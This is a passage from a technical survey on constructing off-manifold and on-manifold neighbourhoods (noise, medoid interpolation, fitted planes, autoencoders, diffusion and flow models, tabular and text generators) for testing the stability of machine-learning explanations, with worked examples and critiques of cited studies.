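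Gaussian noise on images is mostly perpendicular to the data manifold, so the greater similarity between explanations under noise suggests that adversarial training makes explanations more stable off the manifold. Bhusal and colleagues did not run a matching on-manifold test. If explanations also became more stable along the manifold by the same factor, the ratio of off-manifold to on-manifold stability would not change.

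## Neighbourhoods made from random noise and from real data points

Testing Property 4 requires two neighbourhoods around the same input, one that leaves the data manifold and one that stays close to it. Vascotto and colleagues make the first with random noise and the second by moving the input a short way towards a real data point. The second method works well where the data are dense and the manifold curves gently, but it can fail elsewhere.

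### Random noise

The noise generator used by Vascotto and colleagues adds an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each numerical feature. Each categorical feature has probability $\gamma$ of switching to another value, chosen at random from the other values in its column. Both $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ default to 0.05. Vascotto and colleagues standardise the numerical features first, so a $\sigma$ of 0.05 is a twentieth of a feature's standard deviation across the data.

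Switching a category changes a data point much more than the numerical noise does. The networks take categorical columns in one-hot form, with one input for each possible value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the others. A switch changes one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which moves the point a distance of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The Adult data set, a table of census records, has five numerical and seven categorical features in the experiments. Numerical noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a typical length of $0.05\sqrt5 \approx 0.11$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, about 30% of the neighbours ($1 - 0.95^7$) have at least one switched category, and these are more than ten times as far from the original as the rest.

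The generator perturbs each feature separately, so it ignores relations between features and can produce an applicant who is unemployed and has a full-time contract. It can also produce one with 2.07 missed payments. Features at the limit of their range are especially likely to get impossible values. Unless the generator clips its output, half the neighbours of an applicant with no missed payments have a negative number of them, and if three features are at their lower limits, seven in eight neighbours have at least one impossible value.

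Vascotto and colleagues remove highly correlated features before training, partly to make the neighbours more realistic. This prevents contradictions between two columns that nearly duplicate each other. It does not keep values within their allowed ranges or enforce rules that involve several columns, such as a total that has to equal the sum of its parts.

Researchers still use noise of this kind. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) propose a variant of Integrated Gradients and compare its stability with the original's on six image classifiers, using 64 photographs for each. They add noise drawn uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02 to every entry of the image, repeat this ten times and report the largest change in the explanation. They call this score max-sensitivity, but they rescale each explanation to length 1 and divide the change by the length of the perturbation, which makes their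 formula closer to the local Lipschitz estimate.

The 0.02 limit applies to each entry, not to the whole perturbation. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so the noise has a length of about 4.5. In that many dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 0.3% of its length along any given direction, so there is almost no chance that any of ten draws points close to the worst direction. The score therefore in effect tests random perturbations, despite the "max" in its name.

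### Moving towards a medoid

The on-manifold generator uses k-medoids clustering, which divides a data set into $k$ clusters and represents each by one of its own points, the medoid. The medoid is the point with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster. Since it is a real data point, it has a possible combination of features, whereas the mean of a cluster may not. (The mean of several points on a circle, for example, lies inside the circle.)

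Vascotto and colleagues generate a neighbourhood as follows.

1. Cluster the validation data, which they keep separate from the training data, into clusters of about ten points on average.
2. For each medoid, list the $k_M$ nearest other medoids. The default is five.
3. Find the cluster to which the input belongs and pick a medoid $x^M$ at random from that cluster's list.
4. Move the numerical features part of the way from the input $x$ towards $x^M$.
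5. Copy each categorical value from $x^M$ with probability $\alpha_{cat}$, and otherwise leave it unchanged.
6. Generate at least 100 perturbed inputs in this way, then apply the class filter.

The fourth step uses a random weight $w$:

$$\tilde x_{num} = (1-w)\,x_{num} + w\,x^M_{num}, \qquad w \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(100\alpha,\ 100(1-\alpha)\big)$$

This Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, with mean $\alpha$. With the default $\alpha = 0.05$, the neighbour moves on average 5% of the way to the medoid, and about 95% of the weights fall between 0.017 and 0.10.

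The table gives a worked example for one neighbour of a credit applicant. The numerical features are in standardised units, a housing column has been added, and the drawn weight is 0.06.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Missed payments | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.50 | rents |
| Chosen medoid | 1.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 | owns |
| Neighbour | 0.824 | −0.370 | 0.170 | −0.500 | rents |

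The neighbour's income value is $0.94 \times 0.80 + 0.06 \times 1.20 = 0.824$. Missed payments stay the same because the two applicants have the same number. The generator had a 5% chance of copying "owns" but did not. The medoid's numerical features are 0.81 from the original's, so the step is about 0.05 long. If the model gives this neighbour a 0.71 chance of repaying, the neighbour passes the class filter, because both this and the original's 0.72 are above the 0.50 cut-off.

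The medoid generator alters fewer categories than the noise generator at the same nominal setting, because copying a category changes nothing if the input and the medoid have the same value. If three of Adult's seven categorical features differ between the input and the medoid, about 14% of the medoid neighbours have a changed category, compared with 30% of the noise neighbours. Every copied value comes from a real record, but the resulting combination may be impossible. For example, the generator could copy "unemployed" from the medoid and keep the input's full-time contract. The medoid generator can also produce fractional counts, as the noise generator does.

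### One weight or one for each feature

Whether the generator draws a single weight for all numerical features or a separate one for each also affects whether a neighbour stays on the manifold. The weight in the published formula has no feature index, which suggests a single weight. But Vascotto and colleagues also describe $\alpha$ as the probability of perturbing a numerical variable, which would suit a separate draw for each feature. That description does not quite fit the formula, because a Beta-distributed weight is practically never zero, so every feature that differs from the medoid's moves at least slightly.

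A single weight for all features preserves every linear relation that the original and the medoid share, while separate weights generally break these relations. Suppose applicants pay exactly 40% of their income in tax, the original earns 50 and pays 20, and the medoid earns 60 and pays 24. A single weight of 0.05 gives a neighbour who earns 50.5 and pays 20.2, which is still exactly 40%. Weights of 0.08 for income and 0.02 for tax give a neighbour who earns 50.8 and pays 20.08, although 40% would be 20.32.

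Separate weights do have the advantage of exploring more directions. A single weight places every neighbour on a straight line between the original and one of the medoids, whereas separate weights spread the neighbours through a box that has the original and the medoid at opposite corners.

### Does the neighbour stay on the manifold?

A straight line between two points on a curved surface generally leaves the surface. On a circle of radius 1, suppose that the original and the medoid both lie on the circle, at the two ends of a chord of length $c$. A point a fraction $w$ of the way along the chord is at a distance from the centre of

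$$\sqrt{1 - w(1-w)c^2}$$

For a chord of length 0.5 and a weight of 0.05, the step is 0.025 long and the neighbour's distance from the centre is $\sqrt{0.9881} \approx 0.994$, so it is about 0.006 inside the circle. Isotropic noise with the same root-mean-square length has a normal component of $0.025/\sqrt2 \approx 0.018$. The medoid neighbour is about a third as far from the circle as a typical noise neighbour.

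This assumes a single weight for both axes. If the chord ran diagonally across the axes, using a separate weight for each would typically move the neighbour another 0.008 to one side of the chord, more than the error from the curvature.

Shortening the step does not improve the ratio, although it would for a step along the tangent. The chord leaves the circle at a fixed angle whose sine is $c/2$, so here the component perpendicular to the circle is a quarter of the step's length, however small $w$ is. Choosing a closer medoid improves the ratio because it makes the angle smaller. A chord of length $\sqrt2$, which spans a quarter of the circle, has as large a perpendicular component as isotropic noise in the plane.

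The advantage of real data points over random noise increases with the number of ambient dimensions. In the handwritten digits example, with an assumed intrinsic dimension of 24, about 97% of the squared length of random noise was normal to the manifold. For a chord of length 0.5 between two points on a surface that curves like the unit circle, about 6% of the squared length is normal to the surface in any ambient dimension.

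Real data also scatter around any smooth surface, so a deviation of 0.006 matters only if the scatter is smaller than that or not much larger. *Can you trust your explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives this scatter as the reason for using clusters of ten points. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues suppose that a manifold has a certain thickness, and that perturbations that are too small would stay inside that layer and never explore the manifold itself. They report that ten points per cluster were enough in their empirical tests.

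The circle example shows that a medoid can be too close or too far away. Suppose real points scatter around the circle with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the medoid is only 0.02 away, the scatter of the two points produces a normal component of about 70% of the distance between them, and moving towards the medoid is little better than adding noise. At a distance of 0.5, the scatter contributes only about 3%, but the curvature contributes 25%. The distance to the medoid must therefore be large compared with the thickness of the manifold and small compared with its radius of curvature. A fixed cluster size of ten does not guarantee either condition, because the distance between medoids also depends on the number of data points and how many dimensions they fill.

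Vascotto and colleagues illustrate their method with the Swiss roll, a standard test data set in which points lie on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions. Noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ spreads beyond the sheet, while medoid neighbours appear to stay within it even with $\alpha = 0.3$, six times the default. However, the Swiss roll suits the method because the sheet has only two intrinsic dimensions and the plot in the earlier version uses 5,000 points, enough for about 500 medoids.

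### Where interpolation fails

Their cancer data set is much sparser, with 121 validation points, 15 features and 10 medoids. Even if the medoids were evenly spaced on a unit circle, they would be 36 degrees apart. Since $k_M$ is 4, an original point at one medoid would move towards medoids up to 72 degrees away, along chords up to 1.18 long. On the longest chords, 59% of the step would be perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 71% for noise. Ten medoids would cover a higher-dimensional surface even more sparsely.

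Gaps in the data cause a different failure. Suppose a table contains a small, distinct group of 30 people, which clusters of ten reduce to three medoids. Each medoid then has only two others from its own group. With $k_M = 5$, at least three of the five medoids on its list belong to other groups, so most neighbours move into the empty space between groups. If the other group is 4 units away, a step of 5% ends 0.2 into the gap. The same can happen on a Swiss roll with too few points, where the nearest medoid may be on the next layer. The class filter removes such neighbours only if the model's predicted class changes on the way.

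The generator also tests few directions. With a single weight and five medoids, 100 neighbours lie on five line segments, about 20 on each. For small steps and a smooth model, a gradient explanation changes roughly in proportion to the length of the step, so the 20 neighbours on one segment mostly repeat the same measurement at different distances. If the manifold has ten intrinsic dimensions, the five segments leave at least five of its tangent directions untested.

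Those five directions are also not random, because every step goes towards the middle of another cluster. An input at the edge of the data therefore moves mostly inwards. A stability score from such a neighbourhood gives little information about how the explanation changes for slightly more extreme inputs, even if these would be realistic.

### How the class filter sets the size of a neighbourhood

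Both generators end with the class filter. For each data set, Vascotto and colleagues use a grid search to find settings that let at least 95% of neighbours pass the filter on average (97% in the earlier version). Their definition of a neighbourhood also includes a maximum distance $\epsilon$ from the original, but neither generator has a setting for it. In practice, the required pass rate limits how far the neighbours can be from the original.

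Vascotto and colleagues note in the earlier version that perturbations that are too small give very high scores because the neighbours are so close, while ones that are too large make the comparison meaningless. The retention rule guards against the second problem but not the first, because smaller perturbations generally keep the predicted class even more often.

An average of 95% can also hide large differences between inputs. If 900 of 1,000 test points keep all their neighbours and the other 100 keep only half, the average is still 95%. Those 100 would typically be close to a class boundary, and the filter would leave them with neighbours on only one side of it. People deciding whether to rely on an explanation might most want to know how stable it is for inputs like these.

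The main difficulty for Property 4 is that the rule applies to each generator separately, so it makes the two neighbourhoods similar in how often the predicted class changes, but not in distance from the original. The table uses the settings that Vascotto and colleagues list for four data sets. The typical noise length is $\sigma$ times the square root of the number of numerical features. The last column divides that length by $\alpha$ to show how far from the original a medoid would have to be for the two kinds of step to be equally long.

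| Data set | Numerical features | σ | Typical noise length | α | Medoid distance for equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| HELOC | 14 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| White wine | 9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Ocean | 8 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

On Adult and HELOC, any medoid less than 2.2 from the original gives a shorter step than the noise, which favours the on-manifold neighbourhood. On the ocean data, the medoid would have to be within 0.06 of the original for this to happen. Two unrelated points with eight independent standardised features are typically about 4 apart, so even with 3,000 medoids, most of the chosen ones are probably much further away than 0.06, and the noise neighbours would be closer. Spearman's coefficient does not correct for distance, so a difference between the two scores could come partly from these settings.

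The filter also gets stricter when a test involves several models. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) averages the explanations of a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. It keeps a perturbed input only if each model predicts the same class for it as that model predicted for the original. If each model alone keeps 95% of the neighbours, the joint filter keeps between 85% and 95%, depending on how much the rejected neighbours overlap. The filter allows one model to predict a different class from the other two. Because there are only two classes, the method then reverses the signs of that model's attributions so that all three explanations refer to the same class.

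A test can also keep every neighbour instead of filtering them. For each noisy copy, Martino and Tschiatschek explain the class that the model predicted for the original image. The explanations compared are therefore of the same output, but the test includes neighbours that the model assigns to a different class.

### Using real neighbours

A neighbourhood can also consist entirely of real data points, as when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared pairs of criminal-justice records. Bhatt, Weller and Moura, in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-Based Model Explanations* (2020), use neighbours to improve an explanation. According to Vascotto and colleagues, the method combines the explanations from a carefully constructed neighbourhood into a Shapley-value explanation that is less sensitive to the input.

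Using real neighbours requires no assumption about the shape of the manifold, and they contain no impossible combinations of feature values unless the data has errors. But the tester cannot choose how far away they are. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube, and we want a smaller cube inside it that contains 100 of them. The smaller cube has to cover 10% of each feature's range in two dimensions, but $0.01^{1/10} \approx 63\%$ in ten, which is too much for its points to count as slight changes to one input. The cancer data set has 397 training and 121 validation points, so 100 real neighbours would be about a fifth of them all.

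When real neighbours are far from the original point, the correct explanation may differ between them, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the explainer is unstable. Dividing the change in explanation by the distance, as the Lipschitz estimate does, helps when explanations change at a steady rate, but it cannot show how they change close to the original point. Real neighbours work best for large data sets of low intrinsic dimension, where interpolation between medoids is also most accurate.

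### Sampling in a fitted plane

Another option is to estimate the tangent directions from the nearest real neighbours and add noise only along those. Take the neighbours of the input $x$, subtract their mean, and find the $d$ perpendicular directions in which they vary most (their first $d$ principal components). If these directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, a perturbed input is

$$\tilde x = x + Vz, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2 I_d)$$

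where $z$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $s$. These neighbours can lie in any direction within the plane and at any distance from the original. On the unit circle, a step of 0.025 along the exact tangent ends only about 0.0003 outside the circle, roughly a twentieth of the medoid neighbour's distance.

This method also makes it easy to match the size of the noise. Isotropic noise on $m$ features has a root-mean-square length of $\sigma\sqrt m$, and noise in the plane has a root-mean-square length of $s\sqrt d$, so the two are equal when $s = \sigma\sqrt{m/d}$. With the white-wine setting of $\sigma = 0.03$, nine features and an assumed intrinsic dimension of four, $s$ would be 0.045. The two neighbourhoods would then differ in direction but not in typical length, as the comparison for Property 4 requires.

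The accuracy of the plane depends on the neighbours used to fit it. For an input at the edge of the data, they may all be on one side. On the unit circle, neighbours spread evenly over the next 0.5 radians give a line tilted by about 0.25 radians from the true tangent, so about a quarter of each step is perpendicular to the circle, the same as for the chord of length 0.5. Fitting $d$ directions also takes more than $d$ neighbours, and in a sparse data set some of them will be so far away that the surface curves between them and the input.

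The choice of $d$ also matters. If the manifold has four dimensions and we fit five, on average a fifth of each perturbation's squared length is normal to the manifold. If we fit three, we leave one tangent direction untested. Categorical features have no tangent directions, so the generator has to hold them fixed or change them by some other rule, such as copying them from a real neighbour. For images, real neighbours are often too far apart for a local fit, which is one reason to estimate the tangent space with an autoencoder instead, as Srinivas and colleagues did.

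## Neighbourhoods made with learned generative models

A generative model learns the shape of the data from the whole training set, so it can produce new inputs that resemble the data even when the original input has no close real neighbours. These generated neighbours are realistic only if the model has learned the data well, so the tester has to check the model before trusting a stability score that depends on it.

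### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network $E$, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers called its code, and a decoder network $D$, which turns the code back into an input. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the distance between $x$ and $D(E(x))$. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. Training also pulls these distributions towards a standard Gaussian, so that codes drawn from that Gaussian mostly decode to realistic inputs.

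To make a neighbour, encode the input, add noise to the code and decode the result:

$$z = E(x), \qquad \tilde x = D(z + s\eta), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, I_k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of coordinates in the code. The distance from the original depends on the noise level $s$ and on how much the decoder stretches that part of the code space. Everything the decoder can produce lies on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, called the generator's manifold.

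With $s = 0$, this procedure returns the reconstruction $\hat x = D(E(x))$, which generally differs from $x$. In *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation*, Alharthi, Aldarmaki and colleagues (2026) report that an image VAE had a mean squared reconstruction error between 0.0024 and 0.0033 on three image-editing benchmarks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square error was therefore roughly 0.05 to 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would move an image about as far.

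This shift can turn an on-manifold test into an off-manifold one. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, but the autoencoder has learned a circle of radius 0.95. It reconstructs the point (1, 0) as (0.95, 0). Changing the code by 0.02 radians moves the output another 0.019 along the smaller circle. The neighbour is then about 0.054 from the original, and 87% of the squared distance comes from movement perpendicular to the data circle.

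Suppose the model under test is $f = y + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.97)$, where $y$ is the vertical coordinate and $r$ is the distance from the centre. Its gradient is (5, 1) at the original and (0, 1) at both the reconstruction and the neighbour.

| Comparison | Input distance | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Original and reconstruction | 0.05 | 5 |
| Reconstruction and neighbour | 0.019 | 0 |
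| Original and neighbour | 0.054 | 5 |

Moving 0.02 along the true circle would change the gradient by 0.1. Comparing the neighbour only with the original would make the explanation look very unstable, while comparing it only with the reconstruction would make it look perfectly stable. Making both comparisons shows that the whole change occurs between the original and its reconstruction, before any noise is added.

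One way to remove the shift is to use data that already lie on the generator's manifold. Bordt and colleagues did this in two ways when they studied whether attributions align with the data manifold. For their digits, they trained a VAE, drew new codes, decoded them and labelled the results with an auxiliary classifier. Each image then had a known code, so there was no reconstruction error. For data sets that would have needed too large a code for realistic samples, they passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions as the new data set. They trained their classifiers on the new images in both cases. A tester whose classifier is already in use cannot do that, but can add the decoded change to the original input:

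$$\tilde x = x + D(z + s\eta) - D(z)$$

This equals $x$ when $s = 0$.

Encoding a reconstruction again may give a different code from the original's, so it does not solve the problem. Alharthi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the manifolds that the encoder and decoder learned. When they passed 1,000 points from synthetic surfaces through an ordinary VAE ten times, the structure of the points collapsed. They propose an extra training term that penalises the change in the code after decoding and re-encoding. It reduced this drift, but lowered the reconstruction error on the three editing benchmarks by less than 2%.

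Codes that are likely under the Gaussian can also decode badly. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes searches for the smallest code changes that fool a classifier. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, about half of the changes found under one setting produced visible artefacts, even though the changed codes were more likely than the originals. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) perturbs the codes of a VAE for tabular data. Both papers test predictions rather than explanations. Kiourti and colleagues test explanations, using a separate generative adversarial network trained for each input.

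### Tangent directions from the decoder

A decoder also provides an estimate of the tangent directions. For a small change $\eta$ in the code,

$$D(z+\eta) \approx D(z) + J\eta$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes with code coordinate $j$. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

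The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the code space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are stretch factors. Since the $v_i$ are perpendicular, $Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i$, so a code step of length $s$ along $v_i$ moves the output by $s\sigma_i$ along $u_i$. Every small movement on the generator's manifold is a combination of the $u_i$ with non-zero singular values, so these $u_i$ are the manifold's tangent directions.

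Take a decoder with two code coordinates, an angle $\theta$ and a second number $h$:

$$D(\theta, h) = (1 + 0.01h)(\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.01 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ at } \theta = h = 0$$

The singular values are 1 and 0.01. Changing $\theta$ by 0.1 moves the output 0.1 along the circle, while changing $h$ by 0.1 moves it only 0.001 outwards. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that smooth learned models typically have small singular values off the manifold instead of exact zeros, so the tester has to choose how many directions to keep. The same review reports that in practice the directions correspond to small shifts and rotations for images of digits, and to substitutions of words within the same theme for documents.

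Anders and colleagues keep the directions with the $d$ largest singular values and use them to project explanations onto the manifold. On CIFAR-10, where they found the real images too sparse to fit a plane to, this took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

The singular values also show how evenly the code noise covers the manifold. The expected squared distance between $D(z+s\eta)$ and $D(z)$ is approximately $s^2\sum_i\sigma_i^2$. If the singular values are 5, 1 and 0.5, about 95% of that squared distance is along the first direction, and the test hardly covers the other two. Drawing the noise in the input space gives each direction equal weight:

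$$\tilde x = x + s\sum_{i=1}^{d} \xi_i u_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal N(0,1)$$

These neighbours are made by stepping from the original point in directions tangent to the manifold at its reconstruction. *Geometry and Generalization* (2021) points out that when an autoencoder only approximates the identity, the tangent spaces at the two points are different. For example, if a point on the unit circle is reconstructed 0.2 radians further round, each step from the original has a component perpendicular to the circle that is about a fifth of the step's length.

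### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into data in many small steps. For flow matching, the training procedure draws a noise vector $x_0$ and a real input $x_1$ and mixes them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted directions to $t=1$. Diffusion models use other mixing schedules and often add fresh noise during generation.

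One way to make a neighbour is to mix the input with noise and run the model from that point. A starting time $t$ closer to 1 means less noise and a closer neighbour. To see why the result should be close to the data, suppose real inputs lie on a flat manifold, with a standard normal distribution along it and a perpendicular coordinate of exactly 0. After adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both coordinates, the best guess at the clean input sets the perpendicular coordinate back to 0 and divides the coordinate along the manifold by $1+\sigma^2$. This removes all the noise off the manifold but keeps most of the noise along it.

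This division also pulls unusual inputs towards the middle of the data. For an input at 2 on the tangent axis, the denoised neighbours are centred on 1.98 if $\sigma = 0.1$ and on 1.6 if $\sigma = 0.5$. In the second case, the centre shifts by 0.4, which equals the neighbours' standard deviation. As with an autoencoder, the tester should compare the neighbours with the shifted centre as well as with the original input.

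Fukumizu and colleagues prove a more general result for flow models whose training pairs each noise vector with data by optimal transport, which makes the total squared distance between the pairs as small as possible. Under their assumptions, the normal part of a very small perturbation made at time $t_0$ has shrunk by time $t$ to a fraction

$$\frac{1-t}{1-t_0}$$

of its original size, while the tangent part approaches a non-zero limit. Between $t_0 = 0.75$ and $t = 0.99$ the normal part shrinks to 4%. If the perturbation comes near the start, it shrinks to about 1%.

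The other way to make a neighbour is to perturb the starting noise. For a real input, the tester first runs the flow backwards to find the noise that would generate it. This reverses the flow's contraction, so an off-manifold deviation at $t=0.99$ grows about a hundredfold on the way back to the start. Slight camera noise could lead to starting noise unlike anything in training.

Fukumizu and colleagues tested the theory on generated MNIST digits. They added random vectors of length 2 to the 784-dimensional starting noise and followed the flow to $t=0.99$. The results were still recognisable digits, with the changes concentrated at the edges of the strokes. The changes had an effective rank of 24 (the number of directions that account for 95% of their variance), or 181 when the perturbation was added later, at $t=0.75$. The theory explains the difference, because a later perturbation leaves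 the normal part less time to shrink.

The figure of 24 depends on the size and number of the perturbations. Fukumizu and colleagues show eight perturbed digits but do not say how many they analysed. They must have used more than eight, because eight changes cannot have a rank of 24. The result still supports using starting noise to make on-manifold neighbours, since nearly all of the 784 directions had little effect on the final image.

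It also means that random starting noise can produce neighbours that barely differ from the original, which alone will make the stability score high. On CIFAR-10, random perturbations of length 0.55 left the generated images almost unchanged. Perturbations of the same length along the leading singular vectors of the map from starting noise to image changed an aircraft's shape or the visible side of a car. This map acts as a decoder, with the starting noise as the code, so its singular vectors can be used in the same way as a decoder's. Fukumizu and colleagues approximated the leading ones without computing the full 3,072 × 3,072 Jacobian.

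No trained generator is exact, and errors in the predicted directions could push its outputs off the manifold. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) analyse when outputs stay on the manifold despite these errors. Their central condition, alignment, requires the directions in which the final output is most sensitive to small errors to be tangent to the data manifold. Errors then mostly move samples along the manifold. They prove that alignment follows if, near the end of generation, the flow pulls points towards the data and its tangent and normal parts hardly influence each other, among other conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

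For a diffusion model of MNIST, moving a digit along the most sensitive direction produced another recognisable digit, while moving it equally far along the 100th most sensitive produced artefacts. The sensitivities had a small gap near the 20th direction, close to the effective rank of 24 in the flow experiment. But alignment isn't universal, and Chandramoorthy and de Clercq describe a flow-matching model, with a source distribution of eight Gaussians, that lacks this robustness. They also note that their results do not explain memorisation. A model that has memorised its training images could return one of them instead of a slightly changed version of the input.

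Some evaluations of explanations use diffusion models but don't measure stability across neighbouring inputs. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces pixels with realistic content from an inpainting model to test whether an attribution map ranks the important pixels correctly. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses inpainting inside LIME and measures how closely repeated explanations of the same image agree.

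### Tables with mixed features

A decoder for tabular data usually outputs a probability for each possible category. If the tester rounds these to the most likely category, a small change to the latent code either leaves the category unchanged or switches it, and a switch moves a one-hot input by a Euclidean distance of 1.41. Rounding also makes the Jacobian zero or undefined for categorical columns, so the tangent method applies only to the numerical features. Without rounding, the neighbour might be 70% renter and 30% owner, which no real applicant is.

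A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. A conditional GAN also takes a category as input, which helps it produce examples of rare categories. A GAN has no encoder, so the tester must search for a noise vector whose output resembles the original, then perturb that vector. The search may not find a close match, so the distance between the original and the perturbed output depends on the quality of the match as well as the size of the perturbation.

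GANs can also miss much of the data. *TabStruct* (2025) compares tabular generators on α-precision, which is roughly whether generated rows fall where real rows are common, and β-recall, which is roughly how much of the real data the generated rows cover. The reference data score 1 on both. On real-world tables, CTGAN, a widely used conditional GAN, scored 0.66 for α-precision and 0.11 for β-recall, so many real applicants would have no good match among its outputs. On tables simulated from known causal models, CTGAN scored 0.71 and 0.34, while SMOTE, which interpolates between real neighbours, scored 0.60 and 0.83. A learned generator may therefore cover the data less well than simple interpolation.

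Tree-based samplers handle categories without one-hot coding. *Adversarial random forests for density estimation and generative modeling* (2022) introduced a method that trains a random forest to separate real rows from synthetic ones, generates better synthetic rows from the forest's leaves, and repeats until the forest can no longer separate them. Each leaf then covers a small region in which the sampler draws the features independently. To make a neighbour, the tester can keep most of an applicant's features fixed and redraw the others from leaves that match the fixed values. The neighbour's distance from the applicant depends on how many features the tester redraws and on the size of the leaves.

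Sampling features independently within a leaf breaks exact relations between them. Suppose tax is always 40% of income, and a leaf covers incomes from 48 to 52 and taxes from 19.2 to 20.8. The sampler can then combine an income of 48 with a tax of 20.8, which is 43%. Smaller leaves reduce this error but contain fewer real rows to learn from. Adversarial random forests already have uses in explanation other than stability testing. *CountARFactuals* (2024) generates plausible alternative inputs that would change a prediction, and *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) measures how important a feature is given the others.

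### Text

Text has no small continuous steps, so the tester has to replace words or rewrite sentences. One way to do this is with a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context. The tester makes a neighbour by hiding one or more words and inserting others to which the model assigns high probability. The number of replaced words sets the distance. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) was the first to use such models in tests of attribution robustness, where they supply candidate replacements for a worst-case search. However, a likely word may change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "the film was good".

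Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence, often with a language model or by translating it into another language and back. It is harder to control than word replacement. *LIME-LLM* (2026) notes that free paraphrasing often changes syntax, vocabulary and tone together, so any of these could be why an explanation changed. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) uses a language model to write variants at several levels of similarity, from partial copies through light and heavy paraphrases to texts that share only a topic. These levels give a rough scale of distance, though the paper tests attributions to training examples instead of input features. *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of paraphrases, including simpler, wordier and double-negative versions, for testing language models rather than their explanations.

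Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, used rewriting to test stability. Their explainer removes each word in turn and records the drop in the predicted class's probability. They count how often the most important word changes after a perturbation. For BERT and RoBERTa, two small text classifiers, it changed in about 3% of cases after translating the English texts into German and back, or after replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary. It changed in 83% of cases after random word deletion, which leaves broken sentences.

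Part of this gap may come from how they count changes. As printed, their formula compares the positions of the top words. Deleting one word shifts every later word by one place, so the same top word could count as a change. The low rate for back-translation also suggests that many translated texts were nearly identical to the originals, because real rewording would often move or replace the top word.

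To compare explanations of a text before and after rewriting, the units they refer to must survive the rewriting. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) explains safety failures in conversations by identifying the user's messages that contributed to them. Its stability test paraphrases each message separately, so the third message is still the third. After paraphrasing, agreement with the labelled messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9, measured by F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall). F1 here compares each explanation with the labels, not with the explanation of the original conversation, so the drop measures lost accuracy more directly than lost stability.

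In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "paraphrase" for a much simpler change, replacing words with dictionary synonyms at a rate of 20%. Their score is the average similarity between SHAP explanations of different texts with the same label. For BERT on one set of film reviews, replacing words lowered the score from 0.110 to 0.095. Because the score doesn't compare a text with its own paraphrase, this drop does not show how much any single explanation changed.

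### How to check a generator

Sarpong and Commey point out that generative perturbations require an additional model, which also needs validation. Four checks together cover most of the failures above, though each misses some failures.

The simplest way to check whether generated neighbours are on the manifold is to measure the distance from each one to the nearest held-out real input, excluding the original. Comparing this with the distance to the nearest training input helps detect memorisation, because copies will be much closer to the training data. The check is weak for small perturbations. If real inputs are typically 2 apart, moving one of them 0.1 off the manifold changes its distance to the nearest other input from 2 to about 2.0025.

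A classifier trained to separate generated inputs from real ones is more sensitive. The tester could perturb 1,000 held-out inputs once each, mix the results with 1,000 other real inputs, and train the classifier on part of this set. An accuracy of 50% on the rest means the classifier found no difference, though a stronger one might. The tester can repeat the check on random-noise neighbours as a control. If the classifier cannot detect those either, it is too weak to show that the generator's neighbours are more realistic. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) also explains the classifier's decisions to show which features distinguish synthetic rows from real ones.

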